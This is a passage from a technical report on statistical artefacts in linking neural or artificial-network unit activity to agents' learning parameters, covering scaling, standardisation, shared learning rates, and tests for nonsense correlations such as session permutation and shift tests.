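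Changing only the unit of money can reverse the artefact. In the earlier example, with gains of up to $10, the standard deviation of expected utility tripled as ρ rose from 0.75 to 1.25. In general, this rise in ρ multiplies the standard deviation by 0.94√G (derived here), where G is the largest gain in the chosen unit. The standard deviation therefore rises 30-fold when gains are measured in cents, but falls by 70% when they are measured in hundreds of dollars. With β adjusted to match, the agents make the same choices in all three units.

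Curvature and inverse temperature also trade off when researchers fit them to choices. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, compare a risk-averse agent with ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.12 and a risk-seeking one with ρ = 1.2 and β = 0.0188. They give both agents two choices from a widely used set of lotteries. In one, the options are:

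- a 37% chance of 18, and otherwise 41
- a 2% chance of 8, and otherwise 56

Both agents pick the second lottery 74% of the time, and they make the other choice at nearly the same rates. But the lotteries differ in expected utility by 8.6 for the risk-averse agent and by 57 for the risk-seeking one (calculated here). A unit whose activity was proportional to this difference would be 6.6 times as active in the risk-seeking agent.

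Olschewski and colleagues repeatedly simulated 60 choices between random gambles and refitted the model. The estimates of curvature and inverse temperature were correlated at −0.68. A unit whose score is related to inverse temperature could therefore seem related to risk aversion just because of errors in the fit.

*Psychological parameters have units* explains this trade-off through dimensional analysis. If rewards are in dollars, utility is in dollars to the power ρ, so the inverse temperature β must be in dollars to the power −ρ. Comparing β between people with different ρ is therefore meaningless, because the units differ.

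Olschewski and colleagues test one solution, which is to convert each expected utility back into money by raising it to the power 1/ρ. This gives the sure amount that the agent finds as attractive as the lottery. For the pair of lotteries above, these amounts differ by 22.8 for the risk-averse agent and 22.3 for the risk-seeking one (calculated here), so the 6.6-fold difference nearly disappears. Choices can't show whether a brain represents value on this money scale or on the original utility scale.

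In an artificial agent, researchers can measure the internal scale. Many agents output a value estimate, and the researcher knows which rewards the agent was trained on. If that output varies four times as much in one agent as in another, the difference in scale is real. The scale of a hidden unit is more ambiguous when networks are trained separately. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so researchers can double its activity and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network does.

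### Delay discounting

In delay discounting, a reward loses value the longer the agent has to wait for it. A common formula for the value of a reward R after a delay D is R/(1 + kD), where a higher k means a more impatient agent. Raising k can widen or narrow the spread of value, depending on the set of options.

Two small option sets show why (calculated here, with k measured per day). In the first, the agent sees $10 now and $10 in 30 days equally often. In the second, it sees $10 and $20, both in 30 days.

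| Option set | Standard deviation of value, k = 0.01 | Standard deviation of value, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 now or in 30 days | 1.15 | 3.75 |
| $10 or $20, both in 30 days | 3.85 | 1.25 |

Impatience increases the difference in value between two rewards that differ only in delay, but reduces it when they differ only in amount, because it lowers both values. A value unit would therefore vary more in impatient agents if the experiment varies only the delay, and less if it varies only the amount.

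The sign can even change within one experiment. If the options are $10 in 10 days and $10 in 90 days, the spread rises until k reaches 0.033 and then falls, because very impatient agents assign little value to either option. For two delays D₁ and D₂, the spread peaks at k = 1/√(D₁D₂).

Some models add an exponent, so that value is R/(1 + kD^s). Vincent and Stewart (2020), in *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting*, point out that the units of k then depend on s, so researchers can't compare k across people with different exponents. For example, if k = 0.1, value halves after 10 days when s = 1 but after 100 days when s = 0.5. A researcher who ranks agents by k may therefore not be ranking them by impatience. Vincent and Stewart recommend writing the denominator as 1 + (κD)^s, because 1/κ is then always the delay at which value halves.

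### Outcome sensitivity and inverse temperature

Some agents may respond more strongly to the same reward than others. Schaaf and colleagues model this with an outcome sensitivity γ, which multiplies the reward before the agent computes its prediction error:

δ(t) = γr(t) − V(t)

They simulated datasets of 1,000 trials with different values of γ and found a correlation of 0.97 between γ and the variance of the prediction error. Doubling every reward doubles every value and every error, so the variance should grow roughly with the square of γ. If it grew exactly with the square, and γ were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the correlation would be 0.98. The correlation for the inverse temperature, β, was only −0.06, because β affects the choice but does not enter the prediction error.

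Despite this difference, choices alone can't distinguish the two parameters. If the starting values are zero, multiplying all rewards by γ multiplies all learned values by γ, and the softmax rule becomes

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βγ(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the values the agent would have with γ = 1. Only the product βγ affects choices. An agent with γ = 2 and β = 3 behaves exactly like one with γ = 1 and β = 6, but its prediction errors are twice as large. If a researcher fits both agents with γ fixed at 1, the fit will return β = 6 for both and miss the difference in their prediction errors.

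Neural recordings do not make it possible to estimate these parameters separately either. As Katahira and Toyama point out, doubling the reward sensitivity γ has the same effect on predicted neural activity as doubling the coding gain φ. Choices determine only the product βγ, and neural activity determines only φγ, which leaves three unknowns and two products.

Schaaf and colleagues call the resulting differences in estimated gain spurious, while Katahira and Toyama suggest that they may be better seen as real differences in how strongly the brain responds to prediction errors. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how the trial variables are measured. If the researcher measures prediction error in dollars, the unit does respond differently in the two agents. If the researcher measures it on each agent's own subjective scale, prediction error has the same relationship to the unit's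 activity in both, so the unit only tracks prediction error.

Researchers need evidence besides the choices themselves to separate γ from β. Schaaf and colleagues suggest questionnaires on sensitivity to outcomes, tasks in which people place numbers on a line, and response times. They also discuss rewarding people with points, which people may value more similarly than money, but they know of no study that has tested this. In an artificial agent, researchers can inspect the reward signal directly.

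Differences in inverse temperature change the variance of prediction errors in some tasks, although Schaaf and colleagues conclude that they do not matter for studies of prediction-error coding. In the choice between a sure 5 and a gamble on 0 or 10, for example, an agent with ρ = 0.63 gambles on 35% of trials at β = 1 but only 13% at β = 3 (calculated here). The variance of its rewards is 8.7 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 3, although its risk aversion is the same.

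### Forgetting

Many models let the value of an unchosen option decay towards a default, typically zero. Katahira and Toyama simulated two groups of 30 with the same coding gain but different forgetting rates, 0.05 and 0.4 per trial. When they analysed the data with a model that had no forgetting, the estimated gain was significantly lower in the group that forgot faster. The difference disappeared when they added forgetting to the model.

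Forgetting changes the prediction error when an agent returns to an option it has ignored. Suppose the agent has learned that an option's average reward is 0.5, then ignores the option for five trials. With a forgetting rate of 0.05, the learned value falls to 0.39, and the expected error on return is 0.11. With a rate of 0.4, the value falls to 0.04, and the expected error is 0.46. A prediction-error unit would respond about four times as strongly in the agent that forgets faster.

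### How to check a new parameter

These cases show that the effect of a parameter depends heavily on the task, so a formula from one experiment may give the wrong sign in another. A simulation of the actual task is more reliable:

1. List the trial variables that a unit might encode, such as the reward, the value of each option, the value of the chosen option and the prediction error. Write down the units of each.
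2. Build the simulation with the real options, reward schedule, block length and starting values. Let the simulated agents make their own choices.
3. Vary the parameter of interest over its plausible range, with several hundred simulated agents at each setting. Hold the other parameters at typical values at first, then repeat with the combinations found in the fitted agents, since fitted parameters are often correlated.
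4. For each agent, calculate the mean, standard deviation, range and trial-to-trial autocorrelation of every trial variable. Use the same number of trials throughout, because the range tends to grow with the number of trials.
5. Plot each of these statistics against the parameter. If utility is curved, repeat the plots with values converted back into money.

Where a plot is flat, differences in that statistic can't make a unit falsely appear to encode the parameter. A slope shows the direction and size of the artefact to expect from a unit that copies the variable with a fixed coding gain. If the line changes direction, as with the delays of 10 and 90 days, the expected sign of the artefact depends on which agents are in the sample. A trend in value that disappears after conversion into money depends on the chosen scale of utility, so the researcher needs to measure that scale inside the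 agent before relying on the trend.

*Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes a similar check for behaviour, in which researchers measure how strongly a model's predicted choices respond to each parameter under different experimental designs. Running both checks on the same simulations is worthwhile. If choices barely respond to a parameter but the trial variables respond strongly, the researcher will have a poor estimate of the parameter and a large artefact to correct for.

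## How the difference enters the score given to a unit

Some unit scores turn a difference in the spread of value into apparent parameter coding, and others don't. To compare them, take a unit that responds to value in the same way in every agent:

h(t) = φV(t) + noise

The coding gain φ is 1 and the noise variance is 1. As before, the slow learner has α = 0.1, the fast learner has α = 0.5, and the rewards are independent with a variance of 1, so the standard deviation of value is 0.23 in the slow learner and 0.58 in the fast one. The unit responds to value identically in both learners, so any difference in its score comes from the difference in the spread of value.

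### One unit, many scores

The table shows the long-run scores of this unit and of a second unit that encodes prediction error with the same gain and noise (calculated here for normally distributed rewards and noise). The range is the typical gap between the highest and lowest activity in 100 trials. Decoding accuracy is how often the unit's activity correctly indicates whether the variable is above or below its mean.

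| Score | Value unit, α = 0.1 | Value unit, α = 0.5 | Prediction-error unit, α = 0.1 | Prediction-error unit, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope on standardised variable | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Correlation with variable | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Explained variance | 5% | 25% | 51% | 57% |
| Variance of activity | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 2.33 |
| Range of activity | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
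| Decoding accuracy | 57% | 67% | 75% | 77% |

Only the raw slope, from regressing activity on the unscaled variable, is the same in both agents. The reason lies in an identity that holds for any regression on one variable:

slope = correlation × SD(activity) / SD(variable)

For the value unit, this is 0.224 × 1.026 / 0.229 in the slow learner and 0.500 × 1.155 / 0.577 in the fast one, and both come to 1. The fast learner has the higher correlation, but its values also have a larger spread, and dividing by that spread cancels the difference.

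Standardising the variable removes that division, so the slope on standardised value is φ times the standard deviation of value. That slope depends on the agent's learning as much as on the unit. If the researcher standardises the activity as well, the slope becomes the correlation. Standardising only the activity gives a slope of 0.97 in the slow learner and 0.87 in the fast one, a small artefact in the opposite direction.

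The size of the effect on explained variance depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 100, value explains 0.05% of the activity in the slow learner and 0.33% in the fast one, a more than sixfold difference. With a noise variance of 0.01, it explains 84% and 97%. A hidden unit in an artificial network may have no random noise, but anything it responds to other than value counts as noise in this calculation.

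Which learner seems to have the more decodable unit depends on how the researcher measures decoding. By the accuracy measure in the table, value is easier to decode from the fast learner's unit. But the typical error of the best linear estimate of value is 0.22 in the slow learner and 0.50 in the fast one, so by that measure decoding seems better in the slow learner. Its error is smaller because its values stay close to their mean, so even a poor guess is close.

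The raw slope has the same average in both agents, but it is less precise in the slow learner. In 100 trials, its standard error is about 0.5 in the slow learner and 0.2 in the fast one. If a researcher first keeps only the units with a significant slope, they discard close to half of the units in the slow learner and almost none in the fast one, even though the units are identical. The slow learner's remaining units are the ones whose slopes came out high by chance, so they average about 1.3 instead of 1. This selection creates a difference between the agents that the raw slope did not have before.

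A different reward schedule changes these comparisons. Under the slow drift described earlier, value explains 91% of the variance in the value unit's activity in the slow learner and 93% in the fast one. For the prediction-error unit, the explained variance falls from 77% in the slow learner to 66% in the fast one.

### Rectified units

Mean activity is missing from the table because, for a linear unit in a long session, it doesn't depend on the spread of value. This changes if the unit is rectified, meaning that it outputs zero below some threshold. Suppose a noiseless unit's activity is

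h(t) = max(0, V(t) − mean V)

For normally distributed rewards, a rectified value unit, which is active only when value is above its mean, has a mean activity of 1/√(2π), or 0.40, times the standard deviation of value. This is 0.09 in the slow learner and 0.23 in the fast one. Both agents have the same mean value, but the fast learner's value varies more around it, and only the rises above the mean add to the unit's activity. A rectified prediction-error unit has a mean activity of 0.41 in the slow learner and 0.46 in the fast one.

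Features from sparse autoencoders are typically rectified and rarely active, and a high threshold makes the artefact much larger. If the unit above becomes active only when value exceeds its mean by 0.5, it is active on 1.5% of trials in the slow learner and 19% in the fast one. Its mean activity is about 50 times as high in the fast learner (0.062 against 0.001). A researcher could easily describe such a feature as switching on in fast learners.

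Using the raw slope does not prevent this problem, because the slope of a straight line fitted to a curved response depends on which part of the curve the agent's values cover. When value is normally distributed, the slope of a rectified unit on value equals the fraction of trials on which the unit is active. The slope is 0.5 in both agents when the threshold is at the mean, but with the higher threshold it is 0.015 in one and 0.19 in the other. The unit still applies the same function to value in both agents, so it is a spurious parameter unit by the definition given earlier.

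The shape of a unit's response determines whether the artefact raises or lowers its mean activity. A wider spread of value raises the mean if the response curves upwards, as with rectification, and lowers it if the response levels off at high values. An S-shaped response can do either, depending on where the agent's values fall.

### Proportional or normalised coding

So far the unit's gain has been the same in every agent, which makes its activity proportional to value. A unit could instead adjust its gain to the spread of the values it encounters:

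h(t) = κ · V(t)/SD(V) + noise

Here κ is the same in every agent, so the raw gain, κ/SD(V), is higher in agents whose values vary less. The table compares the two hypotheses, with κ = 1 and the same noise as before.

| Score | Proportional, α = 0.1 | Proportional, α = 0.5 | Normalised, α = 0.1 | Normalised, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw slope | 1 | 1 | 4.36 | 1.73 |
| Slope on standardised value | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
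| Explained variance | 5% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If coding is proportional, standardising makes the score correlate positively with the learning rate. If coding is normalised, the raw slope correlates negatively with the learning rate, and standardising removes that correlation. Two researchers with the same recordings could therefore report different results because only one of them standardised.

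The choice matters for many studies. *Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (2019) reviews imaging research from 2013 to 2018 and shows that studies often compare activation between people.

Schaaf and colleagues recommend unstandardised prediction errors. If each person's errors are divided by that person's standard deviation, they point out, the estimated gain must be multiplied by the same number:

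φ_i δ_i(t) = (φ_i · SD_i) · (δ_i(t)/SD_i)

People with identical gains then seem to differ. Schaaf and colleagues also consider normalised coding implausible, because the brain would need to know the standard deviation of all the prediction errors in an experiment before the experiment ended. They found that studies of child and adolescent development rarely report whether they standardised, so it is hard to tell how many results this affects.

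Their argument rules out exact normalisation by the whole session's standard deviation. It is weaker against approximate normalisation, because a neuron could adapt to the spread of recent values without information about future ones. There is also some reason to expect such adaptation, since studies of monkeys and humans find a roughly linear relationship between value and neural activity in tasks whose values differ greatly in scale. A neuron with a fixed gain and a limited firing rate could not easily represent values across all those scales.

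The direct evidence comes from four brain-imaging studies of both hypotheses. For value signals in the prefrontal cortex, normalisation described the differences between people better than proportional coding did. This is a reason not to treat the raw slope as the safe default for value. It provides little evidence about prediction errors, which Schaaf and colleagues were discussing. Also, an imaging signal sums over many neurons, so it could be normalised even if the individual neurons were not.

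In artificial networks, the type of coding may depend on the architecture. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, divides each unit's input by its standard deviation across a batch of training examples. If two separately trained agents both use it, their units are likely to be closer to normalised than to proportional coding. Without this layer, differences in raw slope between separately trained networks may reflect only the arbitrary scale of their hidden units.

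Normalised coding also complicates the definition of a parameter unit. At the same value, a normalised unit is more active in the slow learner, so it counts as a parameter unit if value is the only trial variable on the list. If the list also includes value divided by its standard deviation, the unit copies a trial variable. The second description seems better, because the unit's gain depends on the learning rate only through the spread of value. Under the slow drift, the standard deviation of value differs by only 9% between the two learners, so the gain of a normalised unit would differ by the same amount. If a unit's gain depended directly on α, it would still differ between them.

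### One learning rate for every agent

Imaging researchers often calculate each agent's prediction errors with one shared learning rate because individual estimates are noisy. The regression then compares each agent's activity with prediction errors based on the shared rate rather than the agent's own.

Katahira and Toyama worked out the consequences. Let α be an agent's true learning rate and a the rate used in the analysis. For independent rewards, the slopes the researcher should expect are

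slope on δ = φ · (2 − a)(α + a) / [2(α + a − αa)]

slope on −V = φ · α(2 − a) / (α + a − αa)

Both equal φ when a = α. The second formula applies when the researcher enters the two parts of the prediction error r − V, reward and negative value, as separate regressors. Many researchers do this to check that a signal reflects prediction error and not just reward.

For Katahira and Toyama's simulated patients and controls (α = 0.2 and 0.4, with a = 0.3 and φ = 1), the formulas give expected slopes of 0.97 and 1.03 on prediction error, and 0.77 and 1.17 on negative value. The gap is much smaller for prediction error because it also contains the reward, which the researcher observes without error.

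With 20 people in each group and 100 trials each, the groups differed by d = 0.68 for prediction error and d = 1.96 for negative value. The statistic d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. The slopes on reward did not differ significantly. In theory, a study of this size would find a significant but false difference 50% of the time for prediction error and 99.9% of the time for negative value. Katahira and Toyama reverse the direction of the bias in one sentence of their discussion, but controls have the higher slopes in both their formulas and their simulations.

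The effect of 0.68 is large for a 6% difference in slope because every simulated person has the same gain and sees the same rewards, so the only variation within a group is measurement noise. Real people presumably differ in gain. If their gains had a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected effects would shrink to about 0.2 for prediction error and 1.0 for negative value (calculated here). The artefact for negative value would still be large, but the one for prediction error would be hard to detect with 20 people per group.

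Running more trials makes the problem worse because it reduces the noise in each slope but leaves the bias unchanged. In the original simulation, d would double if the number of trials rose from 100 to 400. Checking that the groups have similar fitted learning rates is not enough to rule out the problem. Katahira and Toyama point out that these estimates are also noisy, so a real difference in learning rate can go undetected in behaviour and still produce a false difference in the neural slopes.

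The same error affects studies that don't compare groups. Katahira and Toyama simulated 200 people whose learning rates fell as a symptom score rose, and analysed them all with the same learning rate of 0.4. The estimated response to prediction error was lower in people with higher symptom scores, although the true response was the same for everyone.

Katahira and Toyama also report that standardising the regressors left their effect sizes unchanged. This is compatible with Schaaf and colleagues' warning, which concerns prediction errors whose standard deviations differ between people because each person's learning rate was fitted individually. Katahira and Toyama's simulated people all had the same rewards and the same assumed learning rate, so their calculated prediction errors were identical, and standardising divided them all by the same number. Standardising the neural signal did weaken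 the group difference, but did not remove it.

Fitting each person separately solves the problem only if the model is right. Katahira and Toyama did this in the forgetting simulation described earlier, but leaving forgetting out of the fitted model still produced false group differences of d = 1.04 for prediction error and d = 1.85 for negative value. The better option switched halfway through the simulated task, and more reversals made the false difference larger.

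Katahira and Toyama describe a study by Kumar and colleagues, who found a weaker response to reward prediction errors in people with unmedicated depression. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the shared learning rate with individually fitted ones, this difference stayed the same size, so the shared rate can't explain it. The difference in response to punishment prediction errors did shrink. Their model didn't include forgetting, and an earlier study had linked depressive symptoms to faster forgetting, so forgetting could still explain both results.

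### Why the signal is still easy to find

These results may seem hard to reconcile with the finding of Wilson and Niv, mentioned at the start, that even a badly wrong learning rate barely changes which signals researchers detect. Both follow from the same formula. If the researcher regresses activity on an incorrect version of the variable, the expected slope is

φ × correlation(true, assumed) × SD(true) / SD(assumed)

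The table applies this to the value signal in Katahira and Toyama's simulation, where the assumed learning rate is 0.3 and the true gain is 1.

| True α | Correlation with assumed value | Ratio of standard deviations | Expected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.974 | 0.793 | 0.773 |
| 0.4 | 0.985 | 1.190 | 1.172 |

The researcher detects a signal by testing whether the slope differs from zero. In noisy data, using the wrong rate multiplies the test statistic by roughly the correlation, which lowers it by 2 or 3% here. The ratio of standard deviations doesn't affect detection, because it changes the slope and its standard error by the same factor. But it fully affects comparisons of slopes between agents, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.77 and 1.17.

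Detection is even more robust for prediction errors. Wilson and Niv show that under a fixed reward schedule, the correlation between two learners' prediction errors cannot fall below 1/√2, or about 0.71. It is lowest when one learning rate is close to 0 and the other close to 1. With 50 trials and equally strong signal and noise, every combination of true and assumed rates still gives a significant result at p < 0.001.

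Because of the same robustness, a good fit is weak evidence of what the signal is. An agent with a learning rate of 0 never updates its expectation, so its prediction error is the reward minus a constant. A pure reward signal therefore correlates at 0.71 or more with any learner's prediction errors. When Wilson and Niv reanalysed a task with drifting rewards, activity in one prefrontal region matched prediction error if they assumed a low learning rate, and value if they assumed a high one.

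This insensitivity also depends on noise. In the nucleus accumbens, where the signal was 0.4 times as strong as the noise, Wilson and Niv could hardly distinguish one learning rate from another. In the prefrontal region, where the signal was 11 times as strong as the noise, they could estimate a learning rate from the neural data, and it averaged 0.36.

Recordings from artificial networks can be far cleaner than that. With 50 trials and equally strong signal and noise, Wilson and Niv's formula gives a test statistic of 6.9 when the correlation is 1 and 4.0 when it is 0.71. When the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the same drop in correlation reduces the statistic from 693 to 7. The signal is still detectable in that case, but the researcher can easily see that the assumed rate is wrong.

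### A published case

*Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding* (Szlak, Aberg and Paz, 2021) linked people's learning strategies to their neural response to prediction errors. Participants chose repeatedly between two shapes, one of which was more likely to give the better outcome. The best strategy, called maximising, is to settle on that shape. Many people instead use probability matching, choosing each shape about as often as it gives the better outcome.

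The study used a model that updates the probability of choosing each shape, with a learning rate α and a second parameter, λ. At λ = 1 the model learns only from positive outcomes and ends up maximising, and at λ = 0 it learns equally from positive and negative outcomes and ends up matching. Szlak and colleagues fitted both parameters separately for each person in each of nine conditions, with 50 trials per condition, and divided people into matchers and maximisers by their values of λ. Brain imaging showed that matchers had a stronger midbrain response to negative prediction errors than maximisers did (p = 0.004), while the groups did not differ in their response to positive ones.

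The unit score was the regression slope of the midbrain signal on the model's prediction errors. The groups differed in learning rate as well as in λ, with higher rates among maximisers, so using one learning rate for everyone could have distorted the scores. Fitting the rate individually avoids this. The methods section doesn't mention standardising. If the slopes were raw, the spread of the prediction errors would not directly change the score.

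Whether that is enough depends on how the two groups' prediction errors were distributed. Suppose that the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the model's probability of choosing the shape, and that the better shape pays off 75% of the time. A matcher's negative errors are then around −0.75 after choosing the better shape and −0.25 after choosing the other. A maximiser who has settled on the better shape has negative errors that are all close to −1. The matchers' errors are thus much more spread out, which could affect the slopes in several ways:

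- If Szlak and colleagues did standardise the errors, proportional coding would give matchers the higher slopes, as they found.
- If the midbrain response levels off for large negative errors, maximisers would have flatter slopes, because their errors all lie where the response has levelled off. This would also produce the reported difference, even if everyone had the same response curve.
- Random mistakes in the calculated errors flatten a slope more when the true errors vary little. For example, if the true standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.58 and the mistakes had a standard deviation of 0.2, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.57 and 0.89. This too would lower the maximisers' slopes.
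- Normalised coding would give maximisers the higher raw slopes, so it can't explain the result.

The direction of the finding is also somewhat unclear. The model defines λ = 0 as matching, but the imaging section associates larger values of λ with matching and reports a positive correlation between λ and the slopes for negative errors. A sign convention might explain this, since a stronger response to a negative error can appear as a more negative slope.

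Szlak and colleagues may well have found a real difference in how the midbrain responds to bad outcomes. Distinguishing it from the alternatives would require comparing the two groups' responses to negative errors of the same size. That may be difficult with these data, because maximisers who have settled on one shape rarely experience small negative errors.

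## Slow variables and false counts of value units

A unit unrelated to value or prediction error can still pass a statistical test for value if its activity drifts slowly. These false positives are more common in agents that learn slowly, so the number of apparent value units can depend on the learning rate even when the agents have no value units.

### Why unrelated series correlate

A slow learner's value may rise and fall only a few times in a session. Neural activity also drifts, for example because the animal tires or the electrode moves. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a neuron that the electrode loses after 100 trials. If those trials happen to form one block of the task, the neuron's activity will correlate strongly with the block, even though the two are unrelated.

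The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with the price of Bitcoin at the time of recording. An ordinary test found a significant correlation in 70.5% of the neurons. With random numbers in place of the price, the figure was 4.9%, about what chance would produce. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 34.7% of the neurons were still significantly correlated with the price.

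Longer recordings don't necessarily reduce false counts of value units. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent step. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites a calculation that the correlation between two long, independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. This figure does not shrink as the walks get longer.

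### The false-positive rate depends on the learning rate

Suppose that value has a correlation of a between one trial and the next, that an unrelated unit has a correlation of b, and that these correlations fall to a^k and b^k over k trials. Across N trials, the correlation between value and the unit averages zero, with a variance of about

(1/N) · [1 + 2 Σ (ab)^k] = (1/N) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With independent trials, the variance would be 1/N. The N trials are therefore worth only

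effective sample size = N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. When rewards are independent, a is 1 − α. The results in the table were calculated for this report, for 200 trials and a test at the 5% level that treats the trials as independent.

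| Unit's correlation from trial to trial | Effective trials, α = 0.1 | False positives, α = 0.1 | Effective trials, α = 0.5 | False positives, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5% | 200 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 23% | 120 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 35% | 96 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 52% | 76 | 23% |

In the bottom row, any correlation beyond ±0.139 (1.96/√200) counts as significant. With 21 effective trials, the true standard deviation of the correlation is 0.218, so more than half of unrelated units exceed that threshold. In a network with 1,000 such units, a researcher would count about 520 "value units" in the slow learner and 230 in the fast one, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that slow learners devote more of their network to value.

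The number of trials cancels out of these error rates, so 2,000 trials would give the same percentages as 200.

The false positive rate also depends on the reward schedule. Under the slow drift described earlier, value changes slowly in both learners, and the general form of the formula gives false positive rates of roughly 64% and 62%. These rates are higher than before but hardly depend on the learning rate.

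Prediction-error units are much less prone to false positives when rewards are independent, because successive errors tend to offset each other. For a unit with a correlation of 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.7% in the slow learner and close to zero in the fast one. False positives become more common under slow drift, where a slow learner's errors keep the same sign for many trials.

The formula shows the direction of the problem, but it is hard to use as a correction. It assumes both series are stationary, meaning their statistical properties don't change over time. It also requires good estimates of how each series correlates with its own past, and a few hundred trials give poor estimates of correlations that last for tens of trials.

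### Common checks that fail

Shuffling the trials destroys the drift that causes false correlations, so correlations in the unshuffled data look exceptional by comparison. Meijer still found 41.5% of neurons significant after this check. Zhu and Xie prove that for two independent random walks, a shuffling test based on distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships, reports a relationship with a probability that approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

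Testing a prediction on held-out trials fails for a similar reason. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable. When the held-out trials were chosen at random, the neurons appeared to predict the variable in every simulation. When runs of consecutive trials were held out instead, the neurons still appeared to predict it in 54% of simulations if the variable switched in blocks and 92% if it drifted. A linear probe on a network's activity could pass a held-out test in the same way.

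Shifting a whole series in time preserves its slow changes, and *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a restricted permutation test. But the common circular version moves the end of the series to the beginning, which creates an artificial jump where the two meet. Harris found many false positives with circular shifting and with phase randomisation, which splits a series into waves and shifts each by a random amount.

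Training also produces drift. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested for influence between pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. All the agents explored less as training went on. An ordinary shuffling test falsely detected influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, and circular shifting barely changed these rates. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced them to 5.25% and 5.50%, because it preserved the overall trend. Even this method gave a rate of 9.8% when one game had four learners instead of one.

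### Session permutation

A neuron that encodes value should match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, turned this into a test:

1. Regress the unit's activity on the values from its own session and record the t-value.
2. Repeat the regression with the values from every other session.
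3. Accept the unit at the 5% level only if its own session gives a more extreme t-value than 95% of the sessions.

This test needs at least 20 sessions per unit. Harris describes a version that sums the association over all sessions, then shuffles which behaviour is paired with which recording. Five sessions are enough for this version because they can be paired in 120 ways. But if each session has different neurons, the result applies only to the population as a whole.

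The test assumes that sessions are interchangeable, which isn't true if they come from agents with different learning rates. Suppose half the comparison sessions come from agents with α = 0.1 and half from agents with α = 0.5. For the unrelated unit in the bottom row of the table, the test is then too lenient for the slow learners, with a false-positive rate of about 10%, and too strict for the fast ones, with a rate of about 0.2% (both calculated here). To avoid this, researchers can compare each session only with others from the same agent, or from agents with similar learning rates.

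### Simulated pseudosessions

If the experimenter generated one of the series at random, a computer can generate more of them. To test for value in a task where rewards do not depend on choices, the researcher:

1. draws a new sequence of rewards from the original schedule,
2. computes the values that the agent would have learned from it, using that agent's own learning rate,
3. measures how well these values match the recorded activity, and
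4. repeats this, say, 999 times and checks whether the real values match better than 95% of the simulated ones.

The test needs only one session, and it avoids the problem of mixed agents because every simulated series has the right learning rate. It requires the researcher to know the rule that generated the rewards. Harris considers it the most reliable of the ten methods he compares, and recommends that experimenters randomise as much as they can so they can use it.

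### Linear shift

When there is only one session and nothing was randomised, the researcher can still use a shift test that avoids the circular jump. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, gives the procedure:

1. Choose a maximum shift K, and cut K trials from each end of one series.
2. Measure how well this central segment matches the simultaneous segment of the other series.
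3. Slide the second segment from K trials earlier to K trials later and measure the match each time.
4. Count the positions, including the unshifted one, where the match is at least as good as without a shift. Accept the relationship at the 5% level if this count is at most 0.05(K + 1).

With K = 19, the unshifted match must beat all 38 shifted ones. The test divides by K + 1, although there are 2K + 1 positions, because neighbouring shifts give similar results and dividing by 2K + 1 can produce up to twice the intended rate of false positives.

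Harris proved that the test is valid for any measure of association as long as the series being shifted is stationary. Value is not stationary at the start of a session, when the agent is still learning the average reward, so a researcher who shifts the values should drop those trials.

Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently proved the same result. In their simulations, every rival test exceeded the 5% error rate in at least one stationary system. The test is less sensitive, however, especially when a unit responds a few trials late. Researchers can allow for a delay, but they must choose it without looking at the data they are testing.

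The test is probably least sensitive in slow learners. Their values change little from one trial to the next, so noise can more easily make a shifted segment match better than the real one.

### Conditional randomisation

In most choice tasks, rewards depend on what the agent does, and agents tend to choose options they value. A unit that responds only to choices can therefore pass any of the tests above. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) addresses such problems by holding the choices fixed and redrawing only what was random.

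In one example, an experiment tests whether an animal can see a stimulus that appears on the left or right. In a "left block", the stimulus is on the left 80% of the time. Choosing the correct side brings a reward 80% of the time, and choosing the wrong side brings one 20% of the time. The animal can do fairly well by repeating rewarded choices, so its choices correlate with the stimuli even if it cannot see them.

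The researcher redraws each stimulus at random, given the block, the choice and the reward on that trial. If the animal chose left in a left block and was rewarded, the left side has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the right side 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the redrawn stimulus is on the left 94% of the time. Without a reward, the two sides are equally likely. The researcher then checks whether the real stimuli match the choices better than the redrawn ones do.

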